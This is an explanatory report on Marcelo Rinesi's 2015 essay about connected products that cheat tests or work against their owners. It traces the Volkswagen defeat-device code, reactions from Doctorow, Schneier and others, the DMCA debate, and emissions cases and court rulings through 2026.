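# Marcelo Rinesi's 2015 essay on the Internet of Things and a "malicious world"

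## What does the essay argue?

Marcelo Rinesi's short essay, written in autumn 2015 for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), is about what happens to rules and inspections once ordinary objects have software in them. In the title, Rinesi warns that people will pay for the Internet of Things with "a vague dread of a malicious world". The essay followed the notice of 18 September in which US regulators accused Volkswagen of programming diesel cars to cheat emissions tests, and Boing Boing's *Internet of Things That Lie* had linked to it by 2 October. The P2P Foundation's blog carries the full text as *A world of unethical objects is upon us*.

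Rinesi was then a data analyst in Buenos Aires who split his time between freelance work and serving as chief technology officer at the IEET, according to MacSurfer's *Welcome to the internet of paranoia*. An earlier biography, on the Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board* page, describes him as a mathematician, IT consultant and writer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the bioethicist James J. Hughes founded the IEET, a non-profit, in 2004. In the IEET's view, a technology is good for society only when people have even access to it and it does not exploit or manipulate them.

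The Internet of Things means everyday objects that contain computers and connect to a network, such as televisions, thermostats, cars and street lights. Kevin Ashton coined the phrase in 1999. A connected product is one of these objects sold to a buyer. The important point for Rinesi's argument is that the maker can keep changing the product's program after the sale by sending software updates.

### The Volkswagen software

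The scandal that prompted the essay was not an Internet of Things case, as Slee (2015) remarked in *Volkswagen, IoT, the NSA and open source software*. The cheating code ran on the engine's computer and used the car's sensors. Rinesi uses the scandal as proof that a manufacturer can design a product to deceive. He introduces the network later in his argument, as a way to change the deception.

Regulators measure a car's emissions on a chassis dynamometer, a rolling road that holds the car in place while its wheels turn. The driver follows a fixed speed profile. The profile for US city driving, FTP-75, is public. It lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles at an average of 21.2 miles an hour. A defeat device is software that weakens emission controls in normal driving while letting the car pass this test.

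In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues analyzed the code of the engine control unit, the computer that governs fuel injection and exhaust treatment. When the engine started, the code checked whether the coolant, fuel and oil temperatures and the air pressure were within set limits. If they were, the car started in test mode, with its emission controls working as the law required. One version accepted any coolant temperature from −50 to 140 °C, so almost every start qualified. The code then kept checking whether to leave that mode. Later versions compared the distance covered with the time elapsed and checked the result against up to seven bands, several of which closely matched the profile of a known official test. If the car strayed outside a band, the code ruled out that band for the rest of the trip. Once it had ruled out every band, the engine switched to its road settings.

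The cheat did not have to detect tests accurately. If the code was slow to rule out a test, a car on the road ran clean for a few extra minutes, which did Volkswagen little harm. The design guarded against the more serious mistake, a car running dirty on the test bench, by defaulting to test mode until the evidence indicated otherwise.

In road mode the engine changed, among other things, how much exhaust gas it fed back into the cylinders. Feeding exhaust back reduces nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to asthma attacks and other respiratory illness, but it produces more soot, which wears out the filter that traps it. Contag and colleagues cite a complaint in which New York's attorney general alleged that Volkswagen's filter would have lasted 50,000 miles at normal load, while the standard required 120,000. Experts interviewed for Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool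 EPA Pollution Tests* listed other gains: fewer warranty claims, better fuel economy and a car that was more fun to drive.

On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx. The joint announcement by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and California, the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, covered roughly 482,000 cars sold in the United States since 2008. The US total later rose to about 590,000 when cars with larger engines were added to the case, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Volkswagen's *The Emissions Issue*, a chapter of its 2015 annual report, puts the worldwide total at around eleven million vehicles.

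### The argument, step by step

Rinesi begins by saying that regulation in general assumes it is dealing with "untrustworthy humans living in a reliable universe". A person's promise to always wear a seat belt is suspect at best, but a test of a lamp's energy efficiency can be trusted. Lamps break and sometimes behave oddly, but they don't draw less power because someone is inspecting them.

Software removes that guarantee. A program can contain a rule such as "if conditions look like a test, do this; otherwise do that", which is a strategy in the sense of game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. The behaviour is strategic because it is chosen according to who is watching and what they will do in response. People still make these choices, although Rinesi writes of objects that lie and jokes that the subject "borders on applied demonology".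 People decided in advance what a Volkswagen would do in each situation, and the car carried out their decision when they were no longer there.

Rinesi states flatly that companies will use this ability, though none of the points above imply that they will. He says other firms will find the temptation as impossible to resist as Volkswagen did, however steep the punishment. He supports this with an analogy to financial fraud, where the gains are huge and the punishment comes late. Organisations commit fraud again despite what happened to those caught before them, and they get better at it.

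Volkswagen's own account of its motives fits this picture fairly well. The strictest US limit allowed 31 milligrams of NOx per kilometre, about a sixth of what Europe then permitted. According to the company, a group of employees below board level changed the software because they could not otherwise meet the limit within the project's schedule and budget. In *The Internet of criminal things*, published five days after the US notice, Corbet (2015) thought that a single engineer acting for a single manager could have done it with one change to the code, and was surprised that so few similar cases had come to light. If cheating is this easy and tempting, the small number of known cases means either that most cheats stay hidden or that most companies resist, and one scandal is not enough to tell which. The essay's generalization from Volkswagen to other companies is probably its least supported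 step.

Rinesi next argues that a technical standard has to be precise to be fair, and that this precision makes a test easy to recognise and defeat. Contag and colleagues make the same point from an engineering perspective, writing that a standardised, public test cycle lets an independent party test openly and fairly but also shows the maker exactly what to look for. In its notice, which Scientific American quoted, the EPA listed the inputs that Volkswagen's software used (steering wheel position, speed, running time and air pressure) and observed that they "precisely track the parameters of the federal test procedure".

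A test may not need to be "predictable" to be "fair". A maker clearly has to know the limit that its cars must meet, but it is less clear that it must also know the speed, length and timing of every measurement. Withholding those details would make results harder to repeat and compare, but it would also make a test much harder to recognise. Rinesi does not consider this possibility.

He does consider what happens when regulators bring in a new test, and his answer is the software update: objects will "get their software updated with new lies" each time. The Volkswagen record turned out to support him better than he could have known in 2015. Contag and colleagues found early versions of the engine software that checked no test profiles at all and later ones that checked seven. The Truth About Cars' *Indictment* (2016) describes something closer still. According to the US indictment that it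 reports, Volkswagen told customers in 2014 that a software update would deal with the problems behind a run of warranty claims. The update's actual purpose was to make the cheat read the angle of the steering wheel, so that it could recognise a test more accurately. (Nobody needs to steer on a rolling road.)

Rinesi thinks it would be unfeasible to find malicious behaviour by reading the code, even if every maker published all of it. Organisations often fail to make sure their own programs behave as intended, and an outsider looking for something deliberately hidden has a harder job. A premium car can contain 100 million lines of code, according to Contag and colleagues. Schneier (2015), in *Volkswagen and Cheating Software*, adds that a company can make its cheating look like a programming mistake, so even finding it may not prove intent.

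Still, "unfeasible" is too strong. Contag and colleagues found Volkswagen's routine by hand, using technical documents that circulate among car tuners, then wrote a program that could look for it in hundreds of other versions of the software. So a search for a known trick can succeed. A regulator facing a new product would have to show that it contains no unknown trick, which is a much bigger task.

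The essay ends by turning from regulation to ordinary life. Rinesi writes that people already experience their computers as unpredictable devices full of programs they never installed, doing unknown things for companies they have never heard of. As software spreads into cars, street lights and buildings, he expects this suspicion to spread too. This is the "vague dread" of the title. It is vague because owners usually can't confirm or dismiss it, since a machine programmed to cheat looks much like a mediocre one from the outside.

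### Three kinds of misconduct

Rinesi moves quickly between three things that a maker might do, and they are worth separating because they have different victims.

Volkswagen lied to inspectors. This report usually calls this test cheating, which means building a product to detect an official test and behave better during it. The maker deceives the regulator, and the public suffers most of the harm. The owner may even get better performance from the car.

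Rinesi argues that a car, television or bathroom scale might comply with every privacy rule, and with its own marketing, when someone buys it. A silent update could then make it report on its owner through well-hidden channels. He expects this to be easy to miss because everything will be receiving updates all the time.

The essay argues that once devices depend on one another, one company's device could degrade a competitor's product, except when regulators are watching. The competitor would lose sales, and the owner of the devices would get poorer service, quite possibly without knowing whom to blame.

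The essay makes two claims, that products will deceive regulators and that they will serve their makers rather than their owners. Cheating on tests necessarily involves deceiving regulators, but spying and sabotage fall under the second claim and could happen in a country with no inspectors. Rinesi connects the claims by supposing that most such conduct will be illegal but profitable, so makers will hide it from the government as well as from the buyer.

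The essay's best-known examples all illustrate the claim about owners. A self-driving car may be slowing down on purpose to give priority to higher-priced models. An energy-saving air conditioner seems less efficient with another company's thermostat, and perhaps it is "just not trying as hard". A television is supposed to use its camera only to follow hand gestures, yet it always seems to offer Disney downloads when children are in front of it. Rinesi presents these as suspicions and does not claim that any such product existed.

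In each case an innocent explanation is available, which is why the difference between misconduct and a fault matters. A worn sensor raises a car's emissions both on the road and on the test bench, so a test will reveal it. An air conditioner that works badly with another maker's thermostat because of a fault will still work badly during an inspection, whereas one rigged by its maker will improve. Misconduct by the maker also differs from an outside hack. Someone who breaks into a television to watch a family is acting against the maker too, and the maker can send an update to close the hole, whereas in Rinesi's scenario the maker's update opens it. Schneier made the same distinction that September, contrasting conventional computer security, which exists to keep outsiders out, with the Volkswagen problem, which he called "malfeasance programmed in at the design stage".

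### Why it pays to cheat only when nobody is looking

A small calculation, which is not in the essay and uses invented numbers, shows how the premises work together. Suppose cheating earns a company 100 and the fine is 500. The company's expected profit from cheating is 100 minus 500 times the chance that inspectors catch the product.

| Product | Gain | Chance that inspectors catch it | Expected fine | Expected result |
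|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Always cheats | 100 | 90% | 450 | −350 |
| Cheats only when unobserved | 100 | 10% | 50 | +50 |

The 100 stands for the premise that cheating is profitable. The 500 stands for punishment that looks steep, like the theoretical maximum of about $18 billion that Volkswagen faced in the United States. The 90% represents the reliable universe, in which a product that breaks the rules on the road also breaks them during inspection. The 10% represents the world after software, on the premises that precise tests are recognisable and that nobody can check all the code.

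Software updates let the maker keep the chance of detection at 10%. If regulators introduce a new test that raises the chance to 30%, the expected profit of 50 becomes an expected loss of 50. If the maker then sends out an update that recognises the new test, the chance falls back to 10% and the expected profit returns to 50. Delays in punishment also make cheating more attractive. A company that counts a distant fine at half its value, 250, expects to make 75.

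With the original fine, cheating is profitable whenever the chance of detection is below 20%, which is the gain divided by the fine. If a regulator could not raise the chance of detection above 10%, the fine would have to exceed 1,000 to remove the incentive. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how likely detection is, and Rinesi offers only the judgement that such products will be "hard to catch". The essay gives no probabilities or data, and it does not estimate how many companies cheat or how much they gain. Volkswagen is its only actual case, and the only timeframe it gives is "the near future".

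The essay offers no remedy either. Corbet, whose diagnosis was much the same, proposed that makers open their code to outsiders, in a form that lets anyone verify that the published program is the one running in a particular car. He granted that nobody might read the code, or that readers might miss what was hidden there, but thought openness would improve the odds considerably and might make a company more determined to stay honest. With the invented numbers, raising the 10% above 20% would be enough, which does not require checking everything. Rinesi had dismissed open code because he considered complete checking unfeasible. He closes by hoping that evasion of the rules on the Internet of Things will not do the kind of systemic damage that large-scale financial misconduct occasionally does.

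## How did the essay spread, and what did readers add?

Most people who shared the essay quoted it at length and added a paragraph or two of their own. One of the first was probably the compiler of a five-item email newsletter, *Even Buildings Will Behave in the Same Vaguely Suspicious Way*, who took the title from Rinesi's text and put the essay at the top. The issue is undated, but it also covers Shell's decision, announced on 28 September 2015, to stop exploring for oil off Alaska.

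On 2 October the novelist Cory Doctorow posted a long extract on Boing Boing, the blog he co-owned, crediting the programmer Jamie Zawinski, who blogs as JWZ, for the link. Doctorow added a more everyday example than any in the essay, the photocopier that works perfectly whenever the repair technician turns up. He wrote that Xerox could now build one on purpose and earn more from service calls. Rinesi had said only that punishment comes late, but Doctorow gave a reason why it might also stay too small to deter. He argued that a fine matching the full cost of the wrongdoing would put the company out of business, and people worry about the employees, customers and shareholders who would suffer with it.

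Help Net Security carried the essay on 7 October as *The price of the Internet of Things will be a vague dread* (2015). On 21 October, The Verge, a technology news site, published a feature by Nick Statt, who had interviewed Rinesi. The feature, a copy of which is on MacSurfer, is the fullest response from that autumn. A day later, The Verge's deputy editor, Ricker, followed with *The Internet of Things will be as corrupt as the companies* (2015). He called Rinesi's view "downright dire" compared with his own complaints, which were mostly about dumb, overpriced gadgets. He also mentioned accusations of test cheating against Samsung, Bosch and Siemens, which the companies disputed. These were the first possible cases beyond Volkswagen that anyone had linked to the argument. Benton's abridged version, published under the same title, kept the warning but left out the accusations.

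Two other republications are undated. In *VW scandal could just be the beginning*, Steffen included back-to-back extracts from Rinesi and the security expert Bruce Schneier in a reading list. The P2P Foundation reprinted Rinesi's whole essay.

### The law against looking inside

Doctorow thought the essay excellent but said it missed a critical factor, the laws that protect digital locks. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids anyone to bypass a software lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. Copyright covers computer programs, so a manufacturer that locks a car's engine code gets this protection for all of it, including any routine for cheating. A researcher can violate the section by breaking the lock just to read the program, even without copying or selling it.

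Doctorow pointed out that regulators have to check the code alone, because independent researchers, consumer groups and competitors take a legal risk if they examine it themselves. This makes the code even harder to check, which was already a problem in Rinesi's essay.

Glyn Moody had already made the point around 21 September in Techdirt's *VW Accused Of Using Software To Fool Emissions Tests*, and Jonathan Corbet had made it two days later. Hackaday's *The DMCA may have allowed Volkswagen to hide ECU software* (2015) also suggested that the company probably got away with it because of the DMCA. Moody added that the EPA had sided with General Motors against letting owners modify the software in their cars, because it feared they would tamper with emission controls. Corbet concluded that the software locks had enabled the crime they were meant to prevent, on a far larger scale.

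The law's role in Volkswagen's case is less clear. Engineers at West Virginia University exposed the cars by measuring their exhaust, which didn't require breaking a lock, and Moody only assumed that Volkswagen had locked the code. Doctorow also overstated the penalty when he wrote that the law makes exposing wrongdoing a felony. Criminal penalties apply only to people who break a lock wilfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain. An academic is more likely to face a civil suit, though the threat of one may be enough of a deterrent.

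The act also allows exemptions, which the Librarian of Congress grants for three years at a time. In October 2015, less than four weeks after Doctorow's post, the Librarian approved one for good-faith security research and another for diagnosing, repairing or lawfully modifying the software in a vehicle. Researchers and car owners had to wait another year before using them on cars. The Librarian renewed both in 2018, 2021 and 2024, and widened them over that period. The current exemptions run until October 2027.

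The exemptions answer much of Doctorow's objection but leave two gaps. They allow a person to break a lock, but they do not allow anyone to distribute the tools for doing so. The research exemption also covers only the search for security flaws and vulnerabilities, and a deliberate emissions cheat may not qualify because it does not expose anyone to an intruder. A researcher looking for the next defeat device could argue that the exemptions apply, but would not have a clear right. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued to have section 1201 struck down, but a federal appeals court rejected its main constitutional challenge in August 2024.

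### Conspiracy or carelessness

In Statt's feature, Rinesi compared modern technology to the delusions of James Tilly Matthews, a Welshman whose drawing of an "air loom" appeared in the early nineteenth-century book *Illustrations of Madness*. Matthews believed that this gas-powered machine communicated with a magnet in his brain and that French agents used it to read his thoughts and control him from a distance. Rinesi found the story tragic but also funny, because the machine was "basically Google and Wi-Fi". He said that what Matthews imagined is now daily life.

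The comparison is only partly fair. Matthews thought hidden enemies had singled him out, whereas an advertising company tracks millions of people and usually gets some form of consent. Rinesi more or less concedes this elsewhere in the feature, where he blames consumers for choosing to ignore the risks of mostly free services and governments for failing to regulate them. His forecast for the Internet of Things was also less sinister than the air loom. He expected it to become a "platform for advertising and user tracking" that would charge people as much as possible for a coffee. This forecast is part of his claim about owners, not the one about regulators.

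Ian Bogost, a game designer and professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told Statt that a conspiracy would almost be preferable to the reality, which he thought was worse because it was so haphazard. He blamed companies that acted first and asked forgiveness later, and governments that had let their control over the technology industry erode, rather than computers themselves. Statt also quoted an Intel executive, Rose Schooner, who said the company did not want policy to get in the way of innovation.

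Some evidence supports the haphazard view. Colby Moore, of the security company Synack, told Statt that certain companies do not know all the ways their own products work. In MetaFilter's thread *internet of things that screw you over* (2017), a reader described returning a leased car and finding that its phone app could still locate the car and honk its horn. After the car went to a new owner in Arizona, the reader tried the horn from California, and the app reported that it had sounded. The reader attributed this to an oversight, and nothing in the story suggests otherwise.

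Bogost and Rinesi agree more than their exchange implies. Rinesi's argument requires only that separate companies each find cheating profitable, not that they conspire. The two men differ over regulators. Bogost said that societies already have the means to control companies and once used them, so the problem is a lack of will. In Rinesi's account, even willing regulators would fail, because their tests assume that objects behave the same way whether or not anyone is watching. The Volkswagen case partly supports both views. Its cars passed official tests for years, as Rinesi's argument would predict, but once regulators had evidence from the road, they forced the company to admit what it had done.

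### "Applied demonology" after 2015

The essay's joke about demonology outlasted most of the discussion. Rinesi had written that the difference between a faulty car and one programmed to cheat intelligently "borders on applied demonology". In his 2015 post, Doctorow extended this into a "demonological approach to science", in which the universe wants to hide its secrets. He later based a whole column on the idea, *Demon-Haunted World*, in the September 2017 issue of the science-fiction magazine Locus.

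Doctorow's column begins with alchemists, who worked in secret, so nobody pointed out the faults in their experiments. When the same procedure gave different results, some concluded that God or the Devil was rearranging the world to keep them from understanding it. Doctorow argues that connected products are bringing this condition back, since they do behave differently depending on who is using them. The analogy is good, but unlike an alchemist who blamed demons, an owner who suspects a rigged product may be right and can hope to prove it.

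Doctorow then misquotes Rinesi as calling modern computer science "applied demonology", a phrase Rinesi used about Volkswagen's cheating. The difference is important because programming a product to deceive is a specific act that an investigator can look for, whereas a charge against a whole discipline would also cover every honest program. The misquotation also appears in Doctorow's 5 September notice of the column, *Our technology is haunted by demons controlled by transhuman life forms* (2017).

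Rinesi's cheats were aimed at regulators and owners, and Doctorow's column added that he expected makers to deceive independent investigators too. His example is WannaCry, ransomware that encrypted people's files in 2017 and demanded payment in Bitcoin for the key. When it reached a new computer, it first tried to contact a website with a long nonsense address. No such site existed, so on an ordinary machine the attack went ahead. Researchers often study malicious programs inside a simulated computer with a simulated internet, where every address returns a response. Doctorow's reading is that WannaCry shut itself down when it got a response because that suggested it was running in a laboratory. A researcher then registered the address and put a real site there, and new infections stopped working all over the world.

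That outcome points to a weakness in this kind of cheating that neither writer discusses. A product that behaves well whenever it detects a test will behave well all the time if someone can make ordinary conditions look like a test. This is much easier to do with a web address than with a car.

Doctorow argued that penalties have to rise when the risk of being caught is low, and he wanted antitrust authorities to dissolve companies that cheat. His reasoning about penalties is sound, but his 2015 post had explained why governments avoid penalties that destroy a company, and he does not say in the column what would change their minds.

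Rinesi's name soon dropped out of the discussion. In DSHR's *The Internet of Things is Haunted by Demons* (2017), the blogger David Rosenthal recommended the column and drew a useful distinction between bugs, which nobody intends, and software that works as its maker intends but against the customer's interests. Neither his post nor the MetaFilter thread, which paired the column with Schneier's essay, mentions Rinesi. One MetaFilter reader had helped develop performance tests for PCs in the 1990s, when makers of graphics cards began to tune their software for the tests. The testers threatened to write about repeat offenders. They also came to use so much code from real programs that any change that raised a card's score would probably help its buyers too. Using real code is a practical answer to Rinesi's worry about precise tests, at least where a test can closely resemble ordinary use.

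### How original was the essay?

Others published much of the essay's central idea within a week of the US notice, perhaps before Rinesi did. Moody wrote around 21 September that objects with programs in them no longer have a single, fixed set of features, which makes it harder to check them against legal standards. He took the phrase "The Internet of cheating things" from a tweet by the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci. By 24 September, NextDraft's *The VW Bug* had quoted her New York Times article on how a smart object can recognise a test and beat it. Tufekci (2015), in *Volkswagen and the Era of Cheating Software*, was more hopeful than Rinesi because she thought well-known methods of testing computers would catch the cheats if regulators adopted them.

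In Stanford CIS's *Volkswagen isn't the first company to use software to break the law*, the law professor Ryan Calo imagined a robotic warehouse that rearranges itself to meet the fire code just before an inspection. He also went beyond Rinesi's account of deliberate strategy by worrying about software that comes to break the law without any engineer intending it.

The closest parallel is Schneier's *VW Scandal Could Just Be the Beginning* (2015), which CNN published on 28 September and he reposted two days later as "Volkswagen and Cheating Software". Rinesi used a lamp as his example of an honest object, while Schneier warned that light bulbs could fool regulators into overestimating their efficiency. Schneier also pointed out that cheating through software needs fewer conspirators, and that a cheat might remain in place after everyone at the company has forgotten it. He wanted manufacturers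 to make their code public because occasional government checks would not be enough. Slee doubted that openness would help much. Many connected products already run on Linux, an open-source system, and its permission settings still lock their owners out.

Rinesi's essay describes a maker that answers each new test with a software update, and one company's device quietly degrading another's. These ideas look like his own, since neither Schneier nor Corbet describes them. But readers mostly quoted the passage about the self-driving car and the air conditioner, which the newsletter, Doctorow, Statt, Ricker and Steffen all reproduced. Rinesi mainly gave them a picture of how such a world would feel to live in.

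The claim about owners is older than the Volkswagen scandal. Bruce Sterling argued in a 2014 essay, *The Epic Struggle of the Internet of Things*, that the technology was chiefly a contest for power among large companies, with the householder as the prize. In 2015 Charlie Stross, another science-fiction writer, described how makers could use connected products to extract payments from their owners. That May, DSHR (2015) quoted the engineer Mike O'Dell, who expected criminals to take over such devices and run global extortion rackets. Rinesi, by contrast, was worried about the devices' makers.

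*De-camouflaging Chameleons*, by the legal scholar Kennedy (2019), is the fullest later version of the idea. It coined the term "chameleon devices" for products that appear to do one job while secretly doing another for somebody else. A maker can build a device this way, or police or criminals can convert it after the sale. A convertible device must contain a reprogrammable general-purpose computer and will probably need a network connection. Kennedy's categories begin with defeat devices and surveillance, as Rinesi's examples do, and go on to weapons, vandalism, domestic abuse, political control and recordings used as evidence in court. The article quotes Schneier's examples at length but does not cite Rinesi.

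Kennedy's definition is more exact than anything in the essay, but it covers both dishonest makers and burglars, who call for different remedies. Kennedy proposes labels showing how transparent and private a product is. Makers would have to publish some code and deposit a copy of other code with a third party. Kennedy also proposes licensing software engineers, which fits the Volkswagen case rather well, since the company's US chief executive blamed "a couple of software engineers". A licence would give such an engineer something to lose by obeying orders, but it would make the engineer easier for the company to blame.

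## Have other products cheated their tests, and can they be caught?

US regulators were accusing manufacturers of programming engines to cheat emissions tests before Kevin Ashton coined the phrase "Internet of Things". In June 1998 Ford agreed to spend $7.8 million to settle allegations over 60,000 Econoline vans. According to the Justice Department's *Ford Motor to Spend $7.8 Million in Clean Air Act Settlement* (1998), an electronic control strategy meant to save fuel pushed the vans' NOx emissions far above the legal limit at highway speeds. That October seven makers of truck engines settled similar claims. The EPA's *Cummins Engine Company Diesel Engine Clean Air Act Settlement* reports a penalty of $83.4 million and total spending by the companies of more than a billion dollars. The truck engines' method was simpler than Volkswagen's. Transport Topics' *Volkswagen Scandal Harkens Back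 to Truck Engine Makers’ 1998 Battle With EPA* (2015) describes engines that ran clean for the five minutes a test took and exceeded the legal limit soon afterwards.

None of this cheating required a network connection. The 1990s cases support Rinesi's prediction that companies would keep giving in to the temptation to cheat. But they also suggest that the temptation comes from engine computers and strict limits, and that connecting products to the internet adds little to it.

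### What companies have admitted since 2015

Volkswagen pleaded guilty to US criminal charges in 2017. It paid about $4.3 billion in civil and criminal penalties there, according to Kennedy. Some of its engineers went to prison, and US prosecutors charged its former chief executive. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak* puts the company's worldwide fines and compensation at more than €32 billion.

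The closest match to Volkswagen is Fiat Chrysler. In 2019 the company agreed, without admitting liability, to a civil penalty of $305 million over more than 100,000 diesel vehicles, as part of a settlement that the Justice Department valued at more than $500 million. In 2022 its US arm pleaded guilty to conspiracy over the same kind of conduct in Jeep Grand Cherokees and Ram 1500 pickups. Rappler (2022) reported that a court sentenced it that August to three years' probation and a fine and forfeiture totaling nearly $300 million. According to the Justice Department's *FCA US LLC Enters Guilty Plea to Fraud Conspiracy*, the company called part of what it did "cycle detection" and "cycle beating". Without the cycle beating, the vehicles could not have both passed the test and earned the "best-in-class" fuel rating that the marketing plan called for.

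Hino, a truck maker owned by Toyota, pleaded guilty in March 2025. The judge imposed a fine of $521.76 million, a forfeiture judgment of $1.087 billion and five years' probation, during which Hino may not import its diesel engines into the United States, as Claims Journal (2025) reported. Hino is a poor example of a product that cheats its tests, because most of the fraud consisted of people misreporting the tests. The Justice Department's *Hino Motors, a Toyota Subsidiary, Agrees to Plead Guilty* says its engineers altered test data, ran tests improperly and invented results for tests they had never run. They also failed to disclose software functions that could weaken the emission controls. Testing was still reliable in Rinesi's sense, and the EPA caught Hino by testing the engines again.

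### What companies have settled

Daimler, the maker of Mercedes-Benz, agreed in 2020 to pay $875 million in civil penalties and about $70 million in other penalties, according to the Justice Department. The case covered about 250,000 diesel vehicles, by the EPA's count. Daimler denied the allegations and any liability, FenderBender (2020) reported.

Cummins, one of the seven companies of 1998, settled again in January 2024 for $1.675 billion, the largest civil penalty under the Clean Air Act. The government alleged that about 630,000 Ram pickups from model years 2013 to 2019 contained defeat devices. The EPA's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the case says that Cummins used one program in the trucks up to model year 2018 and developed a different illegal one for 2019. If the allegation is right, the company put a new defeat device on the market after the Volkswagen scandal, and after the EPA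 had announced that it would look for such devices. This is the best evidence for Rinesi's claim that steep punishment would not deter companies, but it is only an allegation. Still, Fiat Chrysler's later guilty plea shows that a company that settles without admitting wrongdoing may still have cheated.

Penalties have become steeper. The table shows them per vehicle, leaving out recalls, compensation to buyers and Hino's forfeiture, which overlaps with its other payments.

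| Company | Vehicles or engines | US penalties | Per vehicle | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford (1998) | 60,000 | $2.5 million | $42 | Settled allegations |
| Volkswagen (2017) | 590,000 | $4.3 billion | $7,300 | Guilty plea |
| Daimler (2020) | 250,000 | $945 million | $3,800 | Settled, denied liability |
| Fiat Chrysler (2019 and 2022) | 100,000 | $605 million | $6,000 | Settled, then guilty plea |
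| Cummins (2024) | 630,000 | $1.675 billion | $2,700 | Settled allegations |
| Hino (2025) | 105,000 | $1.05 billion | $10,000 | Guilty plea |

A company deciding in 1998 whether to cheat had almost nothing to fear from a fine of $42 a van. A penalty of a few thousand dollars a vehicle is a much larger threat, even after discounting it for the chance of never being caught. Most of the vehicles in the later cases were designed before anyone had paid a penalty that large, so it may be too early to say whether the larger sums deter cheating. Cummins's 2019 trucks are a worrying exception because they were designed after such penalties had been paid.

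### What counts as cheating?

The number of cheats also depends on the legal definition, as an English case shows. About 1.6 million vehicle owners are suing many carmakers over diesel emissions. On 10 July 2026, after a trial of 20 sample vehicles from Mercedes, Ford, Renault, Nissan and Peugeot-Citroën, the judge, Sara Cockerill, rejected most of the allegations.

US rules define a defeat device mainly by its effect. A feature that weakens the emission controls in ordinary driving counts as one unless an exception applies, for instance because the engine needs it to prevent damage. The English High Court required more than proof that the controls work less well on the road. According to *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), the court's summary of its judgment, a defeat device has to sense some feature of the test, and its purpose has to be to make the emission controls work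 better when it senses that feature.

Few devices met that definition. Brick Court Chambers (2026), whose barristers acted for Mercedes, counted one prohibited device among the ten alleged at Mercedes, one among the six at Peugeot-Citroën and none at the other three carmakers. Leigh Day (2026), the claimants' solicitors, counted three cars with prohibited devices out of the 20. Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026) reports that, in the judge's view, even the Mercedes device, which the company had removed with an update in December 2015, did not reduce the effectiveness of the emission controls.

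The judge had declined to follow several rulings of the EU's Court of Justice, which reads the same words more broadly. In 2022, the EU court treated software that cut back exhaust recirculation outside a range of 15 to 33 °C as a defeat device, because much ordinary European driving happens in colder weather. According to the English summary, a broader reading would establish more defeat devices, including some in all five makers' cars, but most of the individual allegations would still fail.

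The ruling could still change substantially on appeal. Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026) reported that on 8 October Cockerill refused permission to appeal, and that the claimants must now ask the Court of Appeal directly. Leigh Day's *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment* (2026) confirms that they intend to. Meanwhile, another judge allowed a trial on damages to go ahead against Mercedes, the only lead defendant that opposed a delay, according to New Law Journal's *Mercedes ‘Dieselgate’ trial given green light* (2026). Mercedes says it owes its customers nothing because they lost nothing, Law360's *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing* reported.

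Rinesi wrote about products that lie, and lying requires intent, so the English definition is closer to his subject than the American one. But it is also much harder to prove from outside that a product meets the English definition. A car that pollutes more in cold weather may be cheating, or its engineers may have been trying to protect the engine, and the exhaust would look the same in either case.

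### Televisions and vacuum cleaners

There is less evidence of cheating on tests outside the motor industry. Ricker mentioned two accusations about appliances in October 2015, but neither led to proof that a product had recognised a test.

Laboratory results suggested that some Samsung televisions used less power during the European energy test than in ordinary viewing. The suspected cause was motion lighting, a feature that dims the screen when the picture moves a lot. Samsung denied cheating and said that the feature was on by default and also worked in people's homes. The following year the Natural Resources Defense Council, a US environmental group, found that such dimming saved a good deal of power on the official US test clip, which has rapid cuts, but little on most real programmes. A television with this feature can use less power in a test without detecting that it is being tested,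 because it responds to motion in the same way everywhere and the test contains an unusual amount of it.

James Dyson, whose company sells rival vacuum cleaners, accused Bosch and Siemens of fitting their machines with electronics that made them draw more power in use than their energy labels implied. Both companies rejected the claim. The official test measured vacuum cleaners with an empty bag, and Dyson complained that the motor worked harder as the bag filled. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice held that sellers did not have to tell buyers that the test used an empty bag. That November the EU's General Court agreed with Dyson that such a test did not reflect normal use and annulled the label rules for vacuum cleaners, but Dyson had not established that anyone had cheated on the test.

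An EU-funded project called ANTICSS, which ran from 2018 to 2021, defined test cheating as designing a product, or writing instructions for the laboratory, so that the product behaves differently in the test and gets a better result. Including instructions is useful, since a maker can use them to cheat without any software. ANTICSS kept a separate category, "jeopardy effects", for products that exploit a weakness in the test without changing their behaviour for it. On the companies' own accounts, the Samsung and Bosch accusations would fit this second category, if they fit either. The project's laboratories also measured appliances under slightly altered versions of the official tests to see whether they still got good results.

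### Catching a cheat from the outside

Volkswagen's cheating was discovered by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, wanted to know why diesel cars polluted more on the road than in the laboratory, and hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure three of them. The engineers drove a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5 on ordinary roads with portable instruments on board. Both Volkswagens passed in the laboratory, but on the road the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted NOx and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The BMW mostly stayed within the limit.

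The university published its results in 2014, but they proved only that something was wrong. Volkswagen offered technical explanations and a recall, but the California Air Resources Board tested recalled cars and found that they still polluted too much. In September 2015, with regulators threatening to withhold approval of the 2016 models, the company admitted cheating. The regulators' power to keep cars off the market was as important as the measurements, and they could use it without first finding the code.

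Road driving defeats this kind of cheat, which works only if the software can recognise the test. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) blames the scandal on the use of a single, precisely defined test, which made recognition a trivial programming task. Volkswagen's software compared each trip with the profiles of a handful of known tests. A trip on a real road, with traffic, hills and petrol stops, has no such profile. To keep emissions low on every trip that might be a test, the software would have to keep them low on nearly every trip, so cheating would gain little.

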